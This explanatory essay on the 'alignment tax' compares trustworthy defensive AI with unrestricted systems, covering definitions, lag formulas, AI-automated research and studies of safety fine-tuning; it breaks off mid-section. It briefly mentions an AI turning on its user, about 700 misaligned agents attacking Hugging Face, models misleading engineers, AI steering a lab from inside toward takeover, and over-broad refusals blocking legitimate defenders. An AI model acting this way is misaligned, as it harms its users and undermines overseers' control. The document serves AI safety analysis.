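# The alignment tax and how far trustworthy defensive AI trails unrestricted systems

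## What is the alignment tax, and what is being compared?

The alignment tax, which some writers call the "safety tax", is the performance, money or time that developers lose by aligning an AI system, compared with an otherwise equal system left unaligned. It can be a lower test score, a bill for extra staff and computing, or a delayed release. Aligning a system means building or modifying it so that it behaves as people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment in nearly the same way and also includes goals and values, though current work is mostly about behaviour.

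The alignment tax matters most when someone is working against the system. Companies and governments use AI to protect people and infrastructure, for instance by finding flaws in software before criminals do. They want trustworthy defensive AI, meaning a system that does what its legitimate operators intend and accepts their oversight. An attacker can run an unrestricted system, which has no safeguards, oversight or limits on its conduct. If the tax is large, a defender could lose to an attacker whose model is no better. The size of the tax depends a good deal on the comparison, and people use "alignment tax" for two quite different measurements.

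A base model is a neural network that has been trained only to predict text or other data, using a very large collection of it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, which changes how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers or actions, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An AI agent is a system that plans toward a goal and carries out multi-step tasks, creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and modify.

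### Where the term comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the argument before the term "alignment tax" was common. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), he imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every shortcut, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He claimed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one would therefore take at least three, and the minimum delay would be two years for any reckless project longer than four years.

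The reasons are mostly ordinary engineering ones. A careful team builds extra parts for monitoring, tests for longer, turns down shortcuts, and has people review every major action, which limits how fast the system can go. Yudkowsky argued largely by analogy. For example, NASA wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line. This is a good reason to expect some delay but weak support for any particular number, because developers train today's models instead of writing them line by line, and the 50% figure was an unmeasured working assumption.

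According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, the first attested use of the phrase is in a talk that Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, and Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" and having one that is competent. The tax was what one gives up by insisting on the first. His slides, published that October as *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019), divide the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence, and coping with AI's effects. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented there that the tax applies only to the alignment branch. On that reading, money a developer spends on making a system better at its job is not alignment tax, even if the developer's accounts list it under safety.

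At one extreme there is no tax. The aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one and costs no more, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other extreme, aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness, which leaves a choice between an unaligned AI and none. Most real cases should fall between these extremes, and in a few the tax is negative because alignment work makes the product better. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* summarises two ways Christiano saw of dealing with a positive tax. People can get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate, or they can reduce it by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align.

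People have since used the term more loosely. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) applies it to a negative correlation among benchmark scores within families of language models, and calls the tax a design choice. Its evidence is that the correlation turns positive when the scores are divided by model width (the size of the network's internal layers). In the Pythia family, it goes from −0.989 to +0.963. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because dividing two sets of scores by the same changing number tends by itself to make them move together. Pythia is also a family of base models, with no aligned version to compare with an unaligned one, so the correlation found there is not a tax in Christiano's sense.

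### Performance, development, time

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, using examples from the time of GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT.

A performance tax is a worse result on some task than the unaligned baseline achieves. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the model's scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training data into the fine-tuning removed most of that loss, though not all of it. (Leike would rather count the loss as the extra computing power it takes to make it good.)

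A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, which covers researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of this does not depend on the model's size, and aligning a model ten times larger would have taken similar effort. The tax therefore becomes a smaller share of the total cost as models get more expensive, unless developers respond by hiring larger alignment teams, which Leike thought they did.

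The third kind, the time-to-deployment tax, is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to use. For GPT-3 it was about nine months. Later the team could reuse much of its data and code, and three months was enough for a pretty good model. Leike did not expect this trend to continue by itself. He expected that more capable models would at some point need new alignment techniques, especially for tasks whose results people struggle to judge, and that the existing pipeline would then save no time.

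### The same model twice, or defender against attacker

Researchers usually measure the tax by comparing one model with and without a safety measure, holding everything else as constant as they can. This is cleaner than comparing different systems, and it tells developers how much they lose by adding the measure. But a defender under attack needs to know whether the best trustworthy system available can beat the best unrestricted system that anyone will send against it. Those two systems will rarely share a base model, a budget or a release date.

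A simple sum connects the two comparisons:

defender's margin = L − T + C

Here L is the defender's lead in the underlying model, which is negative if the attacker has the better one. T is the defender's alignment tax, which the first comparison measures. C is the unrestricted system's own disadvantages, such as the difficulty of hiding it or of getting dependable work from a model that nobody has made dependable. All three are in the same unit, most conveniently months, and a positive margin means the defender is ahead.

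Invented figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose the defender's model is six months ahead, the tax is four months, and the attacker loses one month to burdens of its own. The defender is then three months ahead overall. If the attacker steals a copy of the defender's model, L falls to zero and the defender is three months behind. With the same burdens on the attacker, a defender who has no tax but starts with a model eight months worse is seven months behind. So defenders can be behind even when a laboratory finds "no measurable tax", and they can be ahead despite a large one.

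The terms are not fully independent. A developer that moves computing power from research to safety will have a weaker model next year, and the tax then reappears as a smaller L. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice for an AI lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, safety research delays new capabilities only if its computing power comes from capability research rather than from customers. Gan's baseline simulation gives a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. Shifting computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers that to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. A lab might therefore get most of the available safety benefit without giving up any lead. But Gan treats the stock of computing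 power as already committed, and a company that pays for its next data centre out of sales may still lose some of its lead if it gives customers less computing power.

How much each kind of tax matters depends on the competition. Leike was thinking mainly of markets, where even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because customers can easily switch suppliers. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with more cautious restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though the products also differed in other ways. Leike thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for an AI that does alignment research and doesn't have to compete. For example, if the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

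*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes a similar division from the competitor's side, into performance, cost and date. If the first system past some threshold takes everything, a project whose AI is twice as capable at half the price but arrives 100 days late loses. In a long strategic struggle between powerful factions, the quality of the AI's advice matters far more than its price. Defence against attackers can resemble either case. A security team with a week to close a hole is competing on date, so a time-to-deployment tax hurts it badly. A defender with a large budget can absorb a development tax that would ruin a small company.

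Kokotajlo also states the general worry about the second comparison, which is that among many unaligned AIs, at least one will gain by cutting ethical corners that the aligned ones will not. The size of these gains is an empirical question, but Kokotajlo replies that they may be small, in which case they would decide the outcome only under extremely intense competition.

### What can cost a defender something

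Five constraints can contribute to T:

- Safety training, which is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that makes a model honest, cooperative and unwilling to do harm, and which may weaken other skills.
- Safeguards, meaning trained refusals and separate filters that block or divert requests judged dangerous. They can stop a defender's legitimate request along with an attacker's.
- Human oversight. People who review or approve what the system does need time to do it, and they work at human speed.
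- Restricted training, where the developer leaves out dangerous material, or forgoes a training method that would make the model stronger but harder to supervise.
- Limits on conduct. A trustworthy system does not lie to bystanders, break into third parties' computers or seize resources, even where that would help it win.

People most often confuse alignment with safeguards, because both are called safety. A system is aligned with its operator's intent if it tries to do what the operator wants. Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop it from helping someone who wants something dangerous. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model and trains it not to refuse may end up with a well-aligned assistant that has no safeguards. Conversely, a model can refuse every question about nerve agents and still mislead the engineer in charge of a long task about what it has done.

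Criminals therefore bear some of the alignment tax too. Base models are awkward to work with because, as Leike put it, they aren't trying to help you, and a fraudster needs a helpful model as much as a hospital does. Both sides want the fine-tuning that makes a model helpful, so that part of the tax adds little to the gap between them.

Safeguards may even work against alignment. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (simeon_c, 2026) blames misuse guardrails for an incident in which an AI turned on its user, simeon_c's cofounder. The post suggests that training a model to withstand every attempt at manipulation makes it paranoid about anything near the forbidden topics, even when the user is legitimate. It doesn't test this explanation, but proposes grading prompts by how close they come to cybersecurity and checking whether misbehaviour toward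 the user rises with closeness. For now, the incident is an example of a model that had safeguards against misuse but was not aligned with its user, and the cause is still unknown.

### Three kinds of opponent

L and C depend on who the opponent is. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its operators did not give it. It might be a copy of the defender's own model, or a newer model that the defender does not yet trust enough to use, so the defender may have no lead. Such an opponent could also consist of many agents. About 700 took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to the Redwood Research and METR investigation that MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises.

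A reckless developer is a company or state that skips safety work to get ahead. It can have money, talent and a model close to the best in the world, and it need not intend any harm. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety, which suggests that reckless developers will not be rare. One strategy against them, favoured by the blogger Scott Alexander, is to use a lead for safety work. As *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes it, careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful companies overtake them. In the terms of the sum, they let T grow until it has used up L. The essay opposes the plan on the ground that in practice it amounts to openly racing for dominance. The careful company also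 has to know how far behind its rivals are, and if it overestimates its lead, it will work on safety for too long and be overtaken.

Criminals mostly use models that other people built: an open-weight model, a stolen one, or a commercial service whose safeguards they have bypassed. They already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground marketplaces sell ready-made tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A defender will often start with a lead over a criminal using a downloaded model, and how much of that lead remains depends on the alignment tax. But criminals can also choose their victims, and other defenders' lead does little to help a victim who runs no defensive AI.

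## How does a tax turn into months of lag?

Researchers mostly report an alignment tax as a percentage, but defenders need to know how many months behind it puts them. That depends on how fast AI is improving and whether the tax applies once or repeatedly.

Counting a performance loss as extra computing power, as Leike prefers, makes it possible to convert a tax into months of lag. An aligned model can often recover lost performance by attempting a task several times and keeping the best attempt. If it needs T% more computing power to match the unaligned model's score, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* puts the tax at T%. Always making two attempts is therefore a 100% tax. Leike also gives the example of a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, which he counts as a 40% tax. By his own definition it should be 30%, because only three of the four attempts are extra.

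### From extra computing power to months

Suppose the computing power a defender can use grows G-fold each year. With T as a fraction (so that 100% is 1), a taxed system performs like an untaxed one that has only 1/(1 + T) of its computing power. The defender had that smaller amount at some point in the past, and the lag is the time that has gone by since. Over x years computing power grows by a factor of G to the power x. Setting that equal to 1 + T and solving for x gives

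lag in years = ln(1 + T) / ln(G)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and data going into AI, has published several figures that could serve as G. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The two figures differ because an agent's speed also depends on a chip's memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Li (2026) added these factors to the comparison in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. At 4.6-fold growth, a 100% tax means a lag of about five and a half months, and a 10% tax means a lag of about three weeks.

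Chip sales give a slower growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a 100% tax equals about nine months of lag, and a 10% tax about five weeks.

Neither figure counts improvements in the models themselves. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. For example, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for far less. A defender with a fixed budget gets this whole improvement, so 13 may be the best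 value of G for a small organisation, at least on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

| What grows | Growth per year | 10% tax | 100% tax | 1,000% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5-fold | 5 weeks | 9 months | 31 months |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | 3 weeks | 5.5 months | 19 months |
| Performance per dollar | 13-fold | 2 weeks | 3 months | 11 months |

Because of the logarithm, raising the tax tenfold, from 100% to 1,000%, multiplies the lag by only about three and a half. The same tax causes a longer lag when growth is slow. In 2023, when quarterly additions of computing power were growing roughly sixfold a year, a 100% tax would have caused a lag of about four and a half months instead of nine. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's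 next chips.

In October 2026 the best open-weight model was 6–7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A defender using the best closed model would have that lead over a criminal using the best open-weight one. If we ignore the criminal's own burdens, a 100% tax would erase about half of the lead at the 13-fold rate and most of it at the 4.6-fold rate. At the 2.5-fold rate, it would put the defender two or three months behind. A 10% tax would leave most of the lead at all three rates.

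### What the formula leaves out

Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. If a model refuses to analyse a piece of malicious code, running it twice usually produces two refusals, and the tax on that task is infinite by Leike's measure. Some defensive work is easy to check, such as writing a program to break into a browser, which can be tested directly. A judgement about whether an odd login is an attack is much harder to check, so keeping the best of several attempts helps less.

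The formula also assumes that the defender is already using all the computing power it can get. Often it isn't, and then the tax adds expense rather than delay. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A defender who ran the same test with a model under a 100% tax would pay about $2,000 per version. A browser maker can afford that on the same day, so the lag would be close to zero. The formula fits better where the defender has to search millions of programs and doesn't have enough computing power to search them all.

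World computing capacity is also only a proxy for what one defender has. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power grows fourfold a year. At that rate, a 100% tax means a lag of exactly six months. The leading labs' computing power has been growing faster than the world's. Epoch AI points out that this could end within a few years, if the labs come to hold so much of the world's computing power that they can grow only as fast as chip production. A hospital's budget, by contrast, may hardly grow at all, so it gains computing power mainly from falling prices.

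### Constant and compounding taxes

All these lags come from constant taxes. A defender who is five months behind this year will still be five months behind in ten years, provided T and G stay the same. A compounding tax slows the defender's progress, so the gap keeps widening.

The simplest case is a defender who always advances at (1 − τ) times the rival's rate. After t years the defender is where the rival was after (1 − τ)t years, so the lag is τt. If τ is 10%, the lag is 3.6 months after three years and a full year after ten. (Catching up with the rival's present position would take slightly longer, four months in the three-year case, because the defender is slower.)

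A small compounding tax eventually causes more lag than a large constant one if the contest lasts long enough. At the 4.6-fold rate, a 10% tax on computing power causes a fixed lag of three weeks. A 10% tax on the rate of progress causes a longer lag than that within eight months, and after about four and a half years its lag exceeds that of a constant 100% tax.

Losses can also compound in steps. A defender that permanently loses 5% at each of six model generations keeps 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, of what it would have had. If the loss is in effective computing power, the defender lags by 2.4 months when that power grows 4.6-fold a year, or by four months when it grows 2.5-fold. Each generation adds the same lag, about 12 days at the faster rate or 20 days at the slower one.

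But losses need not carry over from one generation to the next. If every new model starts from a fresh base model and loses 5% of its capability when its developer aligns it, the defender's model is still at 95% of the unaligned model's capability after six generations. The losses multiply when a weakened model helps make its successor, for instance by doing the research or writing the training data.

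Leike's warning about compounding concerns AI that does alignment research. His example of an affordable 1,000% tax assumes that each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work, costing 1% of its development budget before tax, and that the current generation carries this work out. The tax stays affordable only as long as the next generation's isn't much higher than the current one's. Suppose the tax triples with each generation, from 1,000% to 3,000% and then 9,000%. The same 1% of work then costs 11% of the budget, then 31%, then 91%, and by the third generation aligning a model costs almost as much as developing it. (The tripling is invented; Leike gave no rate.)

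He also considered what would happen if someone found an alignment method that keeps working however capable models become. People would then pay for the discovery only once. The outcome would depend on whether they could raise enough money in time, and the tax on the AI doing the work would change it only if the cost was already close to the most they could raise by then.

### When a release delay counts in full

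A delay needs no conversion because it is already measured in months. If two equally good models finish training on the same day, and one developer deploys immediately while the other first spends three months on safety, the second developer is three months behind.

Delays can easily be larger than the lag from a performance tax. The nine months for GPT-3 went on steps that had to be done in order. The team collected prompts and example answers, fine-tuned the model on them, had people compare its outputs, trained a second model to predict those preferences, used that model for reinforcement learning, and had people evaluate the result. By the formula, with 4.6-fold annual growth, a nine-month delay is equivalent to a performance tax of 214%, which means using more than three times the computing power for everything. The later three-month process is equivalent to a tax of about 46%.

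How far a delay sets defenders back relative to an attacker depends on whether the attacker has to wait too. A criminal who uses the same company's commercial service can't start before the release either, so the delay may not set defenders back at all. Defenders lose the full length of the delay against a reckless developer with its own model, or against someone who stole the model's parameters before release. The same is true against criminals with open-weight models, as long as the developers of those models don't depend on the delayed release for data or ideas. A three-month delay would then cut a defender's lead of 6–7 months to 3–4.

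A developer can shorten the effective delay by doing some of the safety work while the model is still training, or by letting vetted defenders use it early.

Repeated delays add up only if the developer can't start on each model until the previous one is ready for use. A developer that trains ten models on schedule but releases each one three months late ends up three months behind. If it has to wait for each model before starting the next, it ends up two and a half years behind. Until recently, developers had little reason to wait, because people did the research.

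### When AI does the AI research

In 2026 AI took over a substantial part of the work of building new AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. These grades may well be generous because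 a Claude model was grading Claude's own contribution, but a steady bias wouldn't by itself explain such a steep rise.

In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). Success varied widely by task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in serving models to users, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI's researchers' use of agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was also recently doubling about every month, according to Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

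Evidence from outside the companies supports the same conclusion. The evaluation group METR tests public models on skills that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these skills are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

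If a taxed model does part of the research, the tax slows progress. As a rough calculation, suppose AI does 26% of the research and a safety measure makes it 10% less productive. Progress then slows by 2.6%, which adds up to a lag of about one month after three years. If AI does 90% of the research, the lag is more than three months. This treats research as separate tasks whose contributions add up. In practice, people or experiments are often the bottleneck, and a somewhat slower AI then matters less. OpenAI made a similar point in September in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). It expected overall progress to be slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggested, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People there still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

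A lag of a given length also matters more if AI speeds up progress. Suppose a reckless developer's first four generations of AI take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and a careful developer takes 10% longer on each. When the reckless developer finishes its fourth generation, after 22.5 months, the careful one has not finished its third. The careful developer finishes its fourth 2.25 months later, a lag that is less than a fifth of the time the first generation took but longer than the fourth took.

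These are invented figures for an extreme case, and nobody has shown that generations will shorten like this. The same automation could also make the tax smaller. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, and could build defences against dangerous agents. This would help a careful developer if AI turned out to be as good at safety research as at making models more capable.

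### A tax that rises and falls

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about AI strategy, treats the tax as a function of how capable the technology has become, whereas the calculations so far give it a fixed size or a steady trend. His safety tax function gives the ratio of safety investment to capability investment that developers need to stay safe at each level of capability. He measures both investments in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months. This is a tax in resources, so it is closer to Leike's development tax than to his performance tax.

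The answer can depend on the unit used to measure the tax. IT之家 reports that, according to Anthropic, safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety's share of a company's computing power is a poor guide to its share of the effort.

For some technologies, the tax almost disappears once someone has solved the safety problem. Error-correcting codes now add little overhead, and fire-resistant materials work in buildings much larger than those they were first meant for. But in computer security, each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings, so defenders have to keep investing. Most technologies fall between these extremes. Cotton-Barratt expects a typical safety tax to peak while people are still working out how to make the technology safe, then settle at a lower long-run level. A developer who always spends 10% on safety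 is safe except when the required tax rises above 10%, as it may near the peak.

Safety is also a matter of degree, so each level of acceptable risk has its own curve. The curves for AI may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the risk from AI peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems are somewhat or considerably better than people at most intellectual work, but not overwhelmingly so. The risk he is concerned with is existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from humanity. A system only about as capable as a person would have trouble causing that, because it would need a power base of its own or enough computing power to run a leading AI lab in secret. It could try to steer an existing lab from the inside, but the lab would be watching for this and could switch it off.

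He expects the tax to have fallen by the time AI is strongly superintelligent. By then, moderately superintelligent systems would have worked out much of the theory of alignment, and developers might know how to build minds that think safely without much supervision. Countries and companies would also share a clearer view of the dangers, making it easier to agree on expensive precautions.

In the middle, AI could automate some kinds of research long before others. If it automates capability research first, the required safety tax rises, because there is more new capability to make safe without a matching increase in safety research. AI could also automate safety research first, which would lower the tax. But Cotton-Barratt sees reasons to expect capability research to come first. It is easier to score automatically, and safety research may require philosophical judgement that AI acquires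 later.

Cotton-Barratt says he is "not super confident" in this picture and offers it mainly to start a discussion. One reader gave only a 30–40% chance that superintelligence would by default have enough philosophical judgement to avoid a catastrophe, even if it was trying to do what its users wanted. Without that judgement, the tax might stay high long after Cotton-Barratt expects it to fall. OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% fit his claim that automation is uneven, but both are for ordinary engineering tasks, so they don't show that safety research will lag.

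A short peak in the tax can cause most of the lag. Suppose safety work slows a careful developer by 5% for two years, by 30% for one year, and by 5% for another two. The total lag is six months, and 3.6 of those months come from the peak year. When the tax falls again, the lag keeps growing, but more slowly.

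## Does safety training make a model less capable?

Safety training is the easiest part of the alignment tax to measure, because researchers can test the same model before and after it. Published losses range from nothing to two-thirds of a model's score on reasoning tests, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers did the training.

### Early results

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried the mildest kind of alignment on Anthropic's early language models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. They began each prompt with a 4,600-word text containing 14 invented conversations between a person and an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. Language models tend to continue in the same manner as the text they are given.

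The tax seemed to shrink or even reverse as models grew. On two tests of writing Python code, the added conversations made small models clearly worse, presumably by confusing them, but improved the scores of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the conversations slightly lowered scores at every size, though changing the test's format moved scores much more. But none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing to do something harmful, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

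OpenAI's InstructGPT, Leike's example of a performance tax, was a stronger intervention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that it did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, and French-to-English translation. When they mixed in training on GPT-3's original training text, the model beat GPT-3 at choosing endings but still trailed it on the other tests. Penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point never fully restored the reading scores, and it made the answers worse by the standard the model was being trained on. Practising a skill seems to preserve it better than limiting how much the model changes overall.

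The alignment tax was negative on requests from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3. Leike's estimate of the whole development tax, 5–20%, was higher because it included people's work.

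This comparison favours InstructGPT, though. Its developers had trained it to produce answers that raters like, while GPT-3 had only learned to continue text. More than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or answering questions, which are closer to what the standard tests measure. InstructGPT also had little of what people now call safety training, and when users explicitly asked for toxic text, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The experiment is good evidence that a model becomes more useful when it learns to do what people want, but we can learn little from it about how much capability a model loses when it is trained to refuse.

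### Refusals against reasoning

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of capability from safety training in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It used three open-weight models with 32 billion parameters each: s1.1, LIMO, and a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. All three were built from the same Qwen model, which already followed instructions but had not been trained to reason.

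The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 safety examples, making five passes through the set. One set, DirectRefusal, paired every harmful question with the same one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long and varied reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model. They measured capability with competition mathematics (AIME24), PhD-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader mathematics test (MATH500). To measure safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers.

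| s1.1 with 32 billion parameters | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal instead | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful questions. For each point drop in harmful answers, accuracy fell by about half a point with DirectRefusal and about a quarter of a point with SafeChain. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss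 there amounts to three problems, but its scores on the two larger tests also fell.

On the other two models, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point, perhaps because a closely related model had written the examples, but harmful answers only fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain lowered LIMO's GPQA score by eight points without making it safer, since harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Some of the alignment tax in these experiments may therefore come from careless fine-tuning on any data and have little to do with safety.

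Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. Huang and colleagues' experiments can't support that claim, because they used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples, and the safety examples contained no mathematics or science to keep the model in practice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to make R1 more harmless while training its reasoning further.

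### Why refusal examples do damage

Fine-tuning on refusals changes the same parameters that a model uses for mathematics. All 1,000 examples in DirectRefusal also show the model thinking for one short sentence before it answers. A model that learns to do this in general will do badly on problems that need pages of working.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, propose a broader explanation. People or other models usually write the safety examples, in wording that the model under training would rarely produce. Training must change the parameters substantially to make that wording likely, which also changes how the model writes about everything else.

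Two experiments tested this on a seven-billion-parameter version of s1.1. In the first, as more refusal examples were added, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like its original ones, and its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. The second kept the number of examples at 600 and replaced a growing share of them with versions that the model had rewritten in its own words. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The second experiment is more convincing because the number and subject of the examples stayed the same. But rewriting may also make the reasoning in the examples longer and more varied, which could explain part of the improvement.

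The model also needed very little of this training. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised its rate of safe responses from 38% to 89%, and 1,000 examples raised it to 99.5%. Xie and colleagues infer that the model could already recognise harmful requests and that the training mostly activated this ability. If so, most of the 1,000 examples added little safety while continuing to damage the model's reasoning.

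### Attempts to remove the loss

Xie and colleagues turned the rewriting into a method called Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR). The model restates each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite rambles or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter restores the original text. Ordinary fine-tuning follows. They compared DGR with the same fine-tuning on the unedited examples, using three safety datasets.

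The model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training. Plain fine-tuning on DirectRefusal cut this to 18.5%, and DGR brought it back to 48.7%. With a second dataset, R1-ACT, the average was 21.1% after plain fine-tuning and 42.3% with DGR. Plain fine-tuning on the third, STAR-1, did less damage, and DGR only raised the average from 40.7% to 44.1%. So even with DGR, the model scored between 9 and 16 points lower than before safety training. The larger s1.1 model still scored about eight points lower, and DGR also reduced its rate of safe responses to disguised harmful requests from 91.6% to 82%.

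The loss disappeared in one variant, in which Xie and colleagues froze the model's original parameters and trained a small add-on at a fifth of the usual learning rate. With DGR's examples, the seven-billion-parameter model then averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score, and gave safe responses 98.7% of the time. The unedited examples didn't harm reasoning in this setup either, but they left the model's scores on three safety tests exactly as they were before training. One good run on a small model is weak evidence, but it suggests that training fewer parameters at a lower learning rate can avoid much of the damage.

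Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in *SAVeR²*. After a warm-up on 100 examples, they trained the model on a mix of harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. For the harmful requests, another language model graded whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety, whether any of the text was harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the answer was still useful.

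The method also stops safety training from pulling directly against reasoning. At each step, training computes one direction of parameter change that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product s·r is negative, the method removes the part of s that opposes r:

s′ = s − (s·r / ‖r‖²) r

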